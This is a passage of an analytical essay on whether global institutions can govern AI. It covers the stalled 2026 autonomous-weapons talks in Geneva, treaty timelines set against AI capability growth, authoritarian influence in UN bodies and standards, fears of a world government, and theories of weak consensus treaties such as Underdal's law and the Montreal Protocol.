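The next review conference, in November 2026, came closer to opening negotiations. In October, 163 states had backed a call for them in a General Assembly committee, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International writes that Russia held up the agenda in Geneva on the Monday. Early in the week a clear majority still supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all of the proposal's operative parts were in brackets. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft committed members to "negotiate,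 by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both phrases were gone, and the members settled on a promise to "elaborate" an instrument within two years.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. But Secretary-General Guterres had wanted one finished by the end of 2026, and any member can still refuse at the next stage.

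Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans had looked for a compromise while Russia stalled in bad faith, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, from the Romanian channel Antena 3. The same report lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries that opposed a binding law, and China and Iran among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. The United States proposed spending five years agreeing on a mandate, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026), which also drew on The Guardian. Democracies that might form an allied coalition on AI were therefore on the resisting side of this negotiation, along with Russia.

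Moving treaty negotiations to the General Assembly would remove the veto. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes the Assembly as the more flexible forum. It also has enough votes to pass resolutions on military AI, having approved one in committee by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. But the United States and Russia, which opposed such resolutions, are two of the states whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover.

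### Fifteen doublings or nine

The Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said when the November talks ended, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The research group METR provides a rough measure of that pace for frontier AI. It tracks the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its long-run estimate was that this length doubled about every seven months, and more recent estimates are closer to four.

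A treaty that takes five years, or 60 months, spans

- 60 ÷ 4 = 15 doublings at the faster rate, which multiplies task length by about 33,000;
- 60 ÷ 7 ≈ 8.6, or about 9 doublings at the slower rate, which multiplies it by about 380.

If a model could do one-hour tasks when the talks opened, then at the slower rate it would be able to do tasks of about nine working weeks by the end, and at the faster rate, tasks of about sixteen working years.

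This calculation extends a past trend and is not a forecast, since progress could slow down or speed up. Nor does a model's danger rise in proportion to how long it can work. But if the trend continued, the systems in use at the end of negotiations would be very different from the ones negotiators had in mind at the start. Any fixed limits in the treaty could be obsolete on the day it took effect.

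Negotiators can reduce that problem by making the rules adjustable. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten controls on listed chemicals by a vote that binds all of them, without a new round of ratification. An AI treaty could handle capability thresholds the same way. The states that refused the word "negotiate" in Geneva would probably resist this too, since they would have to accept future rules they haven't seen.

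A treaty that takes five years to negotiate could still be useful. If the worst dangers are seven years away, negotiators would finish in time if they started now, but not if they started in three years. The argument that treaties take too long is strongest for people who expect catastrophe very soon, but a coalition that takes years to build would also come too late for them.

### Agreements that came quickly

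Bonnie Docherty, an arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, said in Geneva that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months. The Convention on Cluster Munitions took that long, from the start of the process in Oslo in February 2007 to the adoption of a text in May 2008. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines took 14 months from Canada's invitation in October 1996 to signature. In both cases, the organisers had left the forum that required consensus and negotiated with whichever governments were willing. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. Their absence is tolerable when the aim is to stigmatise a weapon, but it is a serious problem if the least careful actor can endanger everyone.

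The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, is the usual example of a quickly negotiated treaty that included the main rivals, but it took almost five years from the first talks to entry into force. The American, British and Soviet governments began discussing a test ban in Geneva in October 1958. Their negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the text ten days later. The US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on 10 October.

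They finished quickly because they dropped the ban on underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify. Checking for those tests would have required inspections on Soviet soil, and Washington wanted seven a year while Moscow offered three. They also settled the text among themselves before inviting other states to join. France and China declined, and China exploded its first bomb, above ground, a year after the treaty took effect. This case supports the view that a few powers should make the deal, though it took them just as long as the treaty in the arithmetic.

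The best counterexample to the gridlock objection is a convention written by members of a global institution, the IAEA, after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. It requires governments to warn others of nuclear accidents that could spread across borders. Members adopted it in September, both superpowers signed at once, and it was in force by late October. The duty was small, since a state need only report an accident, and the convention needed only three states' consent to take effect. A worldwide duty to report serious AI incidents, one of the ideas in the September 2026 call, would be similarly modest.

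The table converts these durations into the same doublings, counting from the event named to entry into force.

| Agreement | Clock starts | Months | Doublings at one every four months | Doublings at one every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | Chernobyl, April 1986 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Montreal Protocol | First session, December 1986 | 25 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Mine ban | Canada's invitation, October 1996 | 29 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
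| Cluster munitions | Oslo meeting, February 2007 | 41 | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| Partial Test Ban | Geneva talks, October 1958 | 59 | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Biological weapons protocol | First session, January 1995 | 78, then collapse | 19.5 | 11.1 |

### Whether national legislatures are quicker

Amodei makes the same complaint about the US Congress. He writes that in the several years Congress can need to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He worries that even policymakers' recent steps are at least a year behind the technology.

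Legislatures have moved faster than treaty conferences when they wanted to. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in a little over seven months, and President Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, while the Baruch Plan was stalled at the UN. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their pace on AI has been more ordinary. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. That took 39 months, about as long as the cluster munitions treaty. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, and the state adopted a milder transparency law a year later.

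A legislature has the advantage that a majority can bind those who object, but only within its own country. Its laws can also make international cooperation harder. The Atomic Energy Act cut off the sharing of nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The Senate can also block American treaties, as Mahley reminded the negotiators in 2001, so a slow legislature slows global agreements too.

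Amodei does not think speed is always good. He says laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. The same would be true of a treaty, which is usually harder to amend than a statute. He now sees an unusual opportunity to act, since the evidence of danger is plain and the public is alarmed. But it is risky to rely on alarm, which produced the Chernobyl convention and the Patriot Act only after disasters had happened, when the first AI disaster might be the catastrophic one. The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 were a milder warning, and so far they have led to the September call but no binding international rule.

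## Influence of authoritarian governments in global bodies

Global institutions are slow, and critics who raise the capture objection also doubt that they would serve everyone once they did act. These critics are mostly concerned about China and Russia. A government can gain influence over a global body through leadership posts, staff, funding, the drafting of texts, voting blocs and technical standards. These channels give very different amounts of control, and other members can regain some of them fairly easily.

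### Posts, staff and money

Critics most often cite the number of leadership posts. In April 2020 Chinese nationals headed four of the UN's fifteen specialised agencies, which are self-governing bodies with their own members and budgets. USCC's *PRC Representation in International Organizations* (2020), a memo by a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists the four as the International Telecommunication Union and the agencies for civil aviation, industrial development, and food and agriculture. French, British and American citizens led one each, according to Heritage Foundation's *6 Upcoming U.N. Elections That Could Impact U.S. Interests*. Lam and Fung's *China already leads 4 of the 15 U.N. specialized agencies* (2020) reported that China was also campaigning to lead a fifth, the World Intellectual Property Organization.

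China lost the March 2020 race to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization to Daren Tang of Singapore, by 55 votes to 28. Over the next six years, the number of UN specialized agencies with Chinese heads fell from four to one because members elected other people when terms ended. By April 2026, only the Food and Agriculture Organization still had a Chinese head. The ITU's general secretariat had no Chinese nationals, according to USCC's *People's Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2026).

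A leadership post also gives less power than its title suggests. Malcolm Johnson, the ITU's deputy head, said in 2022 that the agency's head "doesn't determine policy" (quoted in iTnews' *International Telecommunications Union gets new head*). He pointed out that member states make the main decisions and private companies do most of the work on standards. Johnson had an interest in calming a heated election, and the head does have a public platform. Houlin Zhao, the Chinese engineer who led the ITU until the end of 2022, used his to defend the telecoms company Huawei against American accusations, but he could not vote on the members' behalf.

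Influence through UN staff is harder to measure. The UN Charter forbids officials to take instructions from any government, yet authoritarian states press their nationals on staff to serve their interests, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How the U.S. Should Address Rising Chinese Influence at the United Nations*. The best-documented case comes from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which has had four Chinese heads in a row since 2007. One of them, Wu Hongbo, told Chinese state television in 2018 that he had ordered security staff to remove a Uyghur activist, Dolkun Isa, from a UN meeting the year before, and presented this as defending his country's interests.

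Democracies also gain influence through the staff of international bodies. Every head of UNICEF has been an American. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. The Iraq case is more relevant to AI than Wu's, because an inspector inside a data centre could learn valuable secrets, and every government with a leading laboratory would worry about whom the inspectors really worked for.

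China set up a UN Peace and Development Fund in 2016 and pledged 200 million dollars over ten years, according to the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. That is 20 million a year, well under 1% of the UN's regular budget of more than 3 billion dollars. The office that manages the fund is in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, and the USCC lists a Chinese national as its head, so a citizen of the donor country helps oversee the spending. Compulsory dues give a government more leverage than a fund of this size, since it can leave a body short of money by paying late. The United States has the most leverage of this kind because it owes 22% of the regular budget, against China's 20%.

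### Who writes the text and who votes for it

Russia secured a worldwide treaty on cybercrime by drafting proposals for it. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly adopted Russia's proposal to start negotiations by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. Most Western governments voted against it because they preferred the Council of Europe's existing Budapest Convention. In 2021 Russia submitted a draft treaty that would have covered offences such as extremism and incitement to subversive activities.

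Negotiators dropped most of that. The text they agreed in August 2024 focuses on hacking, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children. Near the end of the talks, Iran called for a vote to delete a clause saying that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. The proposal lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. The Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote that December, and more than 60 governments signed it in Hanoi in October 2025.

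Human-rights groups still object that the treaty obliges members to help each other collect electronic evidence on any crime that carries a prison term of at least four years, because some governments punish dissent that severely. A state may refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. Russia got the subject and the forum it wanted, but not most of the content. A government that wins the vote to open negotiations can force everyone else to take part, but the others then have a say in every clause.

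Voting blocs can shield a member from scrutiny as well as promote its proposals. On 31 August 2022 the UN's human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. In October the United States, Britain and several allies asked the 47-member Human Rights Council to debate the report, but not to investigate or condemn China. The Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar voted with China, and India, Brazil and Ukraine abstained.

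The next day the Council appointed a special investigator on human rights inside Russia by 17 votes to 6, with 24 abstentions. The same number of votes had failed against China, because China persuaded far more governments to vote no instead of abstaining. An AI body run the same way might inspect the laboratories of a middle power but never get a majority for inspecting China's. It might have the same trouble with the United States, since many governments depend on it too.

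### Facial recognition at the ITU

Standards bodies decide how products should work, so a company that writes a standard has a head start in selling products that meet it. In 2019 the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* described leaked documents in which ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other firms proposed ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance. According to IAPP's *Chinese tech companies forming UN facial-recognition standards*, the facial-recognition draft required systems to store the features of detected faces in a database and suggested that police could use the systems in public spaces. Segal (2019) noted in *Cyber Week in Review* that the United States had blacklisted ZTE and Dahua on national-security grounds.

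ITU standards are voluntary, but many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt them as policy. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights online, told the Financial Times that African states tend to accept them because they lack the resources to write their own. American and European firms do much of their standards work in other bodies, which their own industries dominate.

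The ITU dropped one draft standard on face recognition, though it may not be the same draft that the newspaper saw. ITU's *proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017) shows that China Telecom asked for work on the subject in September 2017. That November the agency registered a draft on a closely related subject, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). In 2020 it moved the draft to its traditional approval process, which gives governments a formal say and is used for standards with policy implications. The participants agreed to stop work in April 2021, and the ITU now lists the draft as "Discontinued" without giving a reason.

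This is hard to reconcile with Peterson and Hoffman (2022), who wrote a year later in *Geopolitical Implications of AI and Digital Surveillance Adoption* that Chinese companies had been the "lone proposers" of ITU facial-recognition standards and that many countries had adopted them. They may have had other standards in mind. They think the standards spread largely because no other country offered a workable alternative, which is more useful than their claim about who proposed them. They want the State Department to propose alternatives at the ITU and democracies to subsidise companies that draft standards.

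Leading the ITU is also different from influencing its standards. The 2017 draft failed while a Chinese national still ran the organization. Electing an American leader then did little to change who made proposals. In September 2025, China Telecom, Dahua, the State Grid Corporation of China and Zhejiang Lab submitted the ITU's *Requirements and framework of multi-agent collaborative video surveillance system* (2025).

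### Whether to stay and compete

Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American who heads the ITU, won the 2022 election with 139 votes against 25 for Rashid Ismailov of Russia, according to ITU (2022). The vote was partly a reaction to Russia's invasion of Ukraine seven months earlier, so it is weaker evidence about China than the 2020 defeat of China's candidate to lead the World Intellectual Property Organization. But Bogdan-Martin won again in November 2026, with 164 of 173 votes, while her government was denouncing global governance of AI, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). Four days later, members elected the 48-seat Council that governs the agency between conferences. China has a seat for 2027 to 2030 and Russia does not, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations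 Board* (2026).

Democracies can win secret ballots of this kind if they campaign. In 2019 the Trump administration's preferred candidate to run the food agency finished a distant third, and the Heritage Foundation concluded that Washington would have to put more effort and resources into such races. Washington did so in 2020 and 2022, and the candidate it backed won each time.

Many people conclude that leaving global bodies is the surest way to lose influence to authoritarian governments. The Center for Strategic and International Studies argues that Washington's rejection of the UN's AI talks reinforces a leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill. Similarly, after Trump ordered the United States out of the World Health Organization in January 2025, China pledged the agency $500 million over five years. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found no Chinese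 nationals in the WHO's top leadership as of April 2026.

US withdrawal can't fully explain Chinese influence at the UN. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that Chinese nationals also led four UN agencies in 2015 and 2016, when Barack Obama was president and the United States was active there. Withdrawal probably makes capture easier without being its main cause. A critic who distrusts the UN because of Chinese influence and also wants to leave it must be assuming that the body will not matter afterwards. That is plausible for a discussion forum but less plausible for standards, which other countries go on adopting whether or not Americans helped to write them.

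### Beijing's case for UN oversight

China has supported UN oversight of AI more steadily than the United States has. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI strategy, Beijing issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan that made the UN the main forum and tied the rules to narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries. At the Security Council that September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for governments to develop norms and standards by international consensus. He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls on chips. China also warned that AI governance could become a game for a club of wealthy nations.

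Sceptics see self-interest in China's actions. CSIS thinks China wants to weaken American leadership and gain soft power while the United States withdraws. It also asks how non-democratic states might influence the choice of experts for the UN's scientific panel. However, it describes the results of China's heavy investment in standards bodies as mixed.

China would give much the same speeches whether it was sincere or self-interested, so the speeches are weak evidence of its motives. Its willingness to accept inspection at home would be a better test, and in September 2026 it did not sign the call to explore an institution that could check compliance. Its demand for consensus would also be odd if it wanted to capture a global body, since consensus would let it block rules it disliked but not impose rules on the United States. But China voted for Russia's AI draft in November 2026, when a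 majority was available, so it does not always object to outvoting other countries.

### The fear of a world state

A government that captured today's UN could suppress a debate or distort a standard. It could do far more damage by capturing a body with the power to enter data centres and stop companies from training models. Some people would fear such a body even if it were run honestly.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the secular case in his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*. He argued that totalitarian regimes have tended to weaken because a dictator's successor may be a reformer, as Mikhail Gorbachev was, and because people inside the regime can see freer and richer countries outside it. A single world government would remove the outside comparison, and better surveillance could help a regime keep reformers from rising. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government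 will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He presented these figures as guesses, and they are mainly useful for showing how much his fear depends on political unification, which makes the risk 250 times higher.

Peter Thiel argues that fear of catastrophe could persuade people to accept a tyrannical world government, and he uses the biblical figure of the Antichrist to make the point. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, he described one-world government as the default answer to every existential risk. His example was a global authority that would control all computers and log every keystroke to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI. Caplan had a similar worry about extreme pessimism over the environment.

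The most detailed reply comes from people who do want strict global controls. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Their coalition would

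- prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is below the scale of many of today's near-frontier models;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- keep any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, inside monitored facilities;
- restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, and check on the researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

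They concede that a government could misuse central control of computing and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build an obedient superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards.

That comparison will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon. A reader who thinks it is a century away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant tyranny. But the plan avoids what Caplan feared most, because the United States and China would remain separate states, each using its own spies to check on the other. The more immediate danger is that a government would use the treaty to justify watching its own scientists, and then watch other people as well. International bodies have not become tyrannies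 so far, but none has had powers like these, so their record is only weak evidence that the plan would be safe.

### Whether critics can fear both gridlock and capture

Some critics call the UN both paralysed and a future tyranny, although a body that cannot decide can hardly oppress anyone. A designer can't escape both dangers by choosing the right voting threshold. Suppose a body has *n* members, all of them vote, and a proposal needs *q* votes to pass. Opponents can then block it with *n* − *q* + 1 votes. The votes needed to pass a measure and the votes needed to block it always add up to *n* + 1, or 194 for the General Assembly's 193 members, so raising one lowers the other.

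| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 97 | 97 |
| Two thirds | 129 | 65 |
| Consensus | 193 | 1 |

Each vote added to the passing threshold means authoritarian governments need one more vote to control a body's decisions and one fewer to block them. Abstentions make control easier than the table suggests by lowering the number of votes needed. For example, 79 votes were enough to open the cybercrime negotiations.

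Critics can consistently object that global bodies are both captured by authoritarian governments and paralysed. They can point out that one institution may use several rules, as the ITU does when it elects its head by majority and tries to adopt its standards by consensus. They can also argue that a captured body often does nothing, as the Human Rights Council did on Xinjiang, where governments siding with China voted down a debate. A captured AI regulator would be strict with weak states and inactive towards strong ones. Finally, they can argue that a weak body might gain real powers in a panic, which is roughly Thiel's fear, although the UN's record of paralysis is not evidence for this argument.

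The response to chemical attacks in Syria shows how majority voting can get around a great power's veto. The Security Council had set up a team to identify who was using chemical weapons there, and the team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in November 2017. In June 2018, over Russian opposition, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 82 to 24 to let that organisation assign blame instead. A different majority could also widen an institution's mandate over a great power's objections, but for worse reasons.

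### Weighted votes and narrow mandates

Global bodies can include authoritarian governments while limiting their influence by giving some members more votes than others. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on economic size. The United States has about 16.5% and China about 6%. The biggest decisions need 85%, so the United States alone can block them. A bloc of small states cannot capture the Fund, but the weights fall out of date. Governments agreed in 2010 to give China and other emerging economies a larger share, but the change took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress did not approve it until the end of 2015.

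When members of the ozone treaty vote to tighten its controls, they need two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. Neither group can outvote the other, and no single state can block a decision.

Requiring a majority in each group of states works for the ozone treaty because each group has many members, but only two countries lead in frontier AI. A rule requiring a majority of the states with leading developers would need both countries' support, so each would have a veto. If votes were weighted by computing power instead, the United States would probably dominate, and China would have little reason to join. Scher and colleagues accept the two vetoes and propose an Executive Council that would begin with only the United States and China, since fewer parties can change the rules faster. This removes the risk of a hostile bloc of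 small states but makes the body dependent on relations between Washington and Beijing.

The other option is to limit what the institution may do, so that anyone who captures it gains less. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency deal with nuclear material and have no say over a country's courts or newspapers. The agency's board voted 27 to 3 in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council, so a narrow body can decide contested cases by majority. A narrow mandate is harder to define for AI, because the same chips train language models, forecast the weather and sort surveillance footage. A fixed mandate would also become outdated as the technology changed, but letting members extend it by vote would weaken the protection.

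An institution's designers can also decide what happens when its members disagree. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, large training runs are illegal until the body approves them, so deadlock leaves the limit in place, whereas it would leave developers free if training were legal until forbidden. The plan's rule makes deadlock much less dangerous for people who fear AI and much worse for those who fear losing its benefits. The body would still have to make some decisions. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If limits on research failed to slow this progress, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate, and either member of a two-member council could refuse to lower it.

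## Why rules agreed by everyone tend to be weak

Critics who raise the lowest-common-denominator objection expect any agreement reached by a worldwide body to require too little, because the government that wants the weakest rules can hold out until the others give way. They expect this even if the body reaches agreement in time and in good faith.

### Underdal's law

The political scientist Arild Underdal stated this argument in general form in a 1980 book about fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. He called it the "law of the least ambitious program". When every significant party must agree, and each judges a proposed rule in isolation, the group can adopt nothing stricter than its "least enthusiastic party" will accept.

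*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) sets out the law's three assumptions: governments decide by unanimity or consensus, choose whatever they expect to serve them best, and care only about their own gains and losses. Under these assumptions, the most reluctant government vetoes any rule that it likes less than having no agreement.

The unanimity assumption is usually realistic. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47% of cases but the practice in 79%.

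Underdal later limited the law to pivotal parties, the states that the others cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect even though the United States had rejected it. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so they are not pivotal for AI, but the United States and China almost certainly are. A worldwide AI treaty could therefore be stricter than its most reluctant member wanted, but not stricter than the United States and China would accept.

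### Five states and a testing rule

Suppose five states, A to E, want a common rule on how many weeks developers must test a frontier model before releasing it. (All figures are invented.) A would accept at most 12 weeks, B 9, C 6, D 3 and E none. They hold 40%, 20%, 15%, 5% and 20% of frontier computing power, respectively. Without an agreement, nobody tests, because each government fears that its developers would fall behind.

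If all five must agree, E's position limits the rule to zero weeks. A smaller club can adopt a rule as strict as its most reluctant member will accept.

| Members | Weeks of testing | Share of computing power covered |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 100% |
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 80% |
| A, B, C | 6 | 75% |
| A, B | 9 | 60% |

The best club depends on the danger. If the harm from untested models adds up, the club of two is better by a sensible measure, weeks multiplied by share of computing power, which gives it 5.4 against 4.5 for the club of three. If a single untested model could cause the catastrophe, the club of three is better because it leaves 25% of computing power outside instead of 40%, though some danger from outside remains with either club.

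The table also assumes that members will test while outsiders release their models at once. If C accepted six weeks only on condition that E did the same, the club of three would lose C.

Payments can change the result. Suppose each week of testing costs E $2 billion a year, and each week beyond its limit of three costs D $0.5 billion a year. To get both states to accept six weeks, the club of three would have to pay $12 billion a year to E (6 × $2 billion) and $1.5 billion to D (3 × $0.5 billion). The six-week rule would then cover all frontier computing power, for a total of $13.5 billion a year.

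The payments would need to differ by state. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that a single offer to everyone wastes money, because compliance costs some states more than others. If the club offered D the same 12 billion as E, the bill would rise to 24 billion. Separate deals avoid that waste but take more negotiating, and they reward a government for exaggerating its reluctance.

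The club could also threaten to cut outsiders off from its chips and cloud services. If that would cost E 15 billion a year, E would do better to accept the rule even without payment. If it would cost E only 8 billion, the club would also have to pay E at least 4 billion. The threat works only if E believes it. A cut-off would hurt the club too, and a state with a fifth of the world's frontier computing power might find other suppliers.

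European governments overcame a veto in this way in the 1980s, when they negotiated limits on pollution from large combustion plants. Britain was the most reluctant member. According to Hovi and Sprinz, the others compensated Britain's former partners, and Britain made concessions once it was isolated, even though it could still have blocked the directive.

The outcome also depends on the starting point. In the example, no agreement means no testing, which suits E. If a six-week rule were already in force and changing it required unanimity, A could stop E from abolishing it. Hovi and Sprinz point to the UN sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have prevented the sanctions, and once they were in place any permanent member could block their removal. A unanimity rule therefore protects the status quo, which can be a strict rule if governments adopt one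 during a brief period of alarm.

### Why good compliance can mean little

All five states would comply perfectly with a zero-week rule. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a similar point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), arguing against scholars including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes. These scholars had observed that governments mostly keep their treaties although hardly anyone punishes violations. They blamed most violations on vague wording, limited capacity and changed circumstances, so they recommended transparency and technical help instead of sanctions.

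Downs and colleagues replied that governments choose which treaties to make. They imagined a school official who compares orchestras in two districts and finds that the one that rehearses far less makes no more mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but that orchestra may have switched to easier music. Counting violations without considering how much a treaty requires is the same error.

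They measure difficulty by a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They admit that any estimate of depth is crude, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty.

They also modelled two countries that each charge 100% tariffs and agree to lower them. Either can gain for a while by cheating, and the other can punish it by raising tariffs again. A 5% cut holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. That limit depends on the model's assumptions, but the general result is that stricter agreements need stronger enforcement.

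Enforcing agreements between states is difficult because no higher authority governs them. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) therefore studied treaties that members keep only because leaving would make them worse off. In both of his models, such treaties achieved little when many countries shared the resource being protected.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Each country can cut its pollution at a cost of 9.5, and every cut is worth 1 to each country in the world. In a treaty with ten members, each gains 10 − 9.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other nine would each get 9 − 9.5, a loss, so they would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its 0.5. No member therefore has a reason to leave. With eleven members, one could leave and still benefit from the other ten's cuts without making its own. The treaty therefore settles at ten members,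 whether the world has ten countries or 200.

For 200 countries to stay in the treaty, the cost would have to be between 199 and 200, and each would then gain less than 1. *A Theory of International Co-operation* formally proves a similar result, that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain cooperation among about 200 countries only when the gains are small.

The five states could do better with payments and trade penalties, which the models leave out. The models also fit AI imperfectly. A government that thought a reckless training run could kill its own citizens would have a selfish reason to restrain its developers even if no other government did, so it would be less tempted to leave an agreement than it would be with pollution.

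### Gilligan's challenge

In later work, Downs and colleagues also argued that agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that this follows only if every member must adopt the same policy. If members can accept different limits, those that want strict limits need not relax theirs to suit the reluctant ones, because a country that wants to keep polluting gains nothing when its neighbours pollute more.

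His numerical example also has five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. In a treaty that includes everyone, the fifth cuts to 1.34 and the total falls to about 2.2. If the four leave the fifth out, it stays at 2 and they cut less, so the total is about 3.5. The four are willing to give up more when the fifth joins because its cut makes the treaty more valuable to them.

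Gilligan's result depends on the assumption that there is no treaty that round unless every invited state accepts, which he acknowledges is a limitation. The fifth state would prefer to stay outside and benefit from the others' cuts, but the model removes that choice.

The bigger problem for AI is that, for some risks, one country's precautions can't make up for another's lack of them. A deep cut in one country's pollution can offset a shallow cut elsewhere, but twelve weeks of testing in country A does not make an untested model in country E any safer. Giving states different duties makes more sense when their capabilities differ. A country with no frontier developer could only have to report large chip purchases while the leading countries accepted inspections, and neither duty would weaken the other.

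### What 224 studies of treaties found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) combined the existing quantitative research on treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effect of a treaty among more than two countries. They could pool the results of the 82 higher-quality studies, which Nautilus reports covered 53 treaties. Because the studies measured different things, from child labour to trade, the team converted the results to a common statistical scale.

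Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. For the environment, human rights, humanitarian affairs, maritime matters and security, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was linked to the most harms, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

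Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice linked to better results. Enforcement here meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a fine or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not linked to better results. This favours Downs and colleagues over the Chayes school, although trade treaties worked with or without enforcement.

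Smaller negotiating forums were also associated with larger effects. Treaties that countries negotiated through economic bodies such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. Poirier and Hoffman think consensus talks among many countries may gradually weaken a treaty's text, much as Underdal's law implies. But UN bodies also take on harder subjects, which may partly explain the difference between forums. A government that lowers a tariff gets something in return from its trading partners, whereas one that stops torturing prisoners does not.

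Governments that want a rule to work are more likely to write penalties into it, and they might have complied without them. The synthesis is good evidence that most treaties outside trade have disappointed, but weaker evidence that adding a penalty to a weak AI treaty would make it work.

### How the Montreal Protocol became broad and strict

The best-known exception among environmental treaties is the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members have phased out 98% of these substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Every UN member had ratified it by 2009.

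The Montreal Protocol's membership and requirements were both limited at first. When it took effect in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, though Gilligan notes that they accounted for 82% of world CFC consumption. The original text required rich countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date to 1996.

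Several features made that possible:

- **A threshold for starting.** The treaty could not take effect until countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members did not have to fear acting alone.
- **Trade penalties.** Members banned trade in the chemicals with non-members, which made staying outside expensive.
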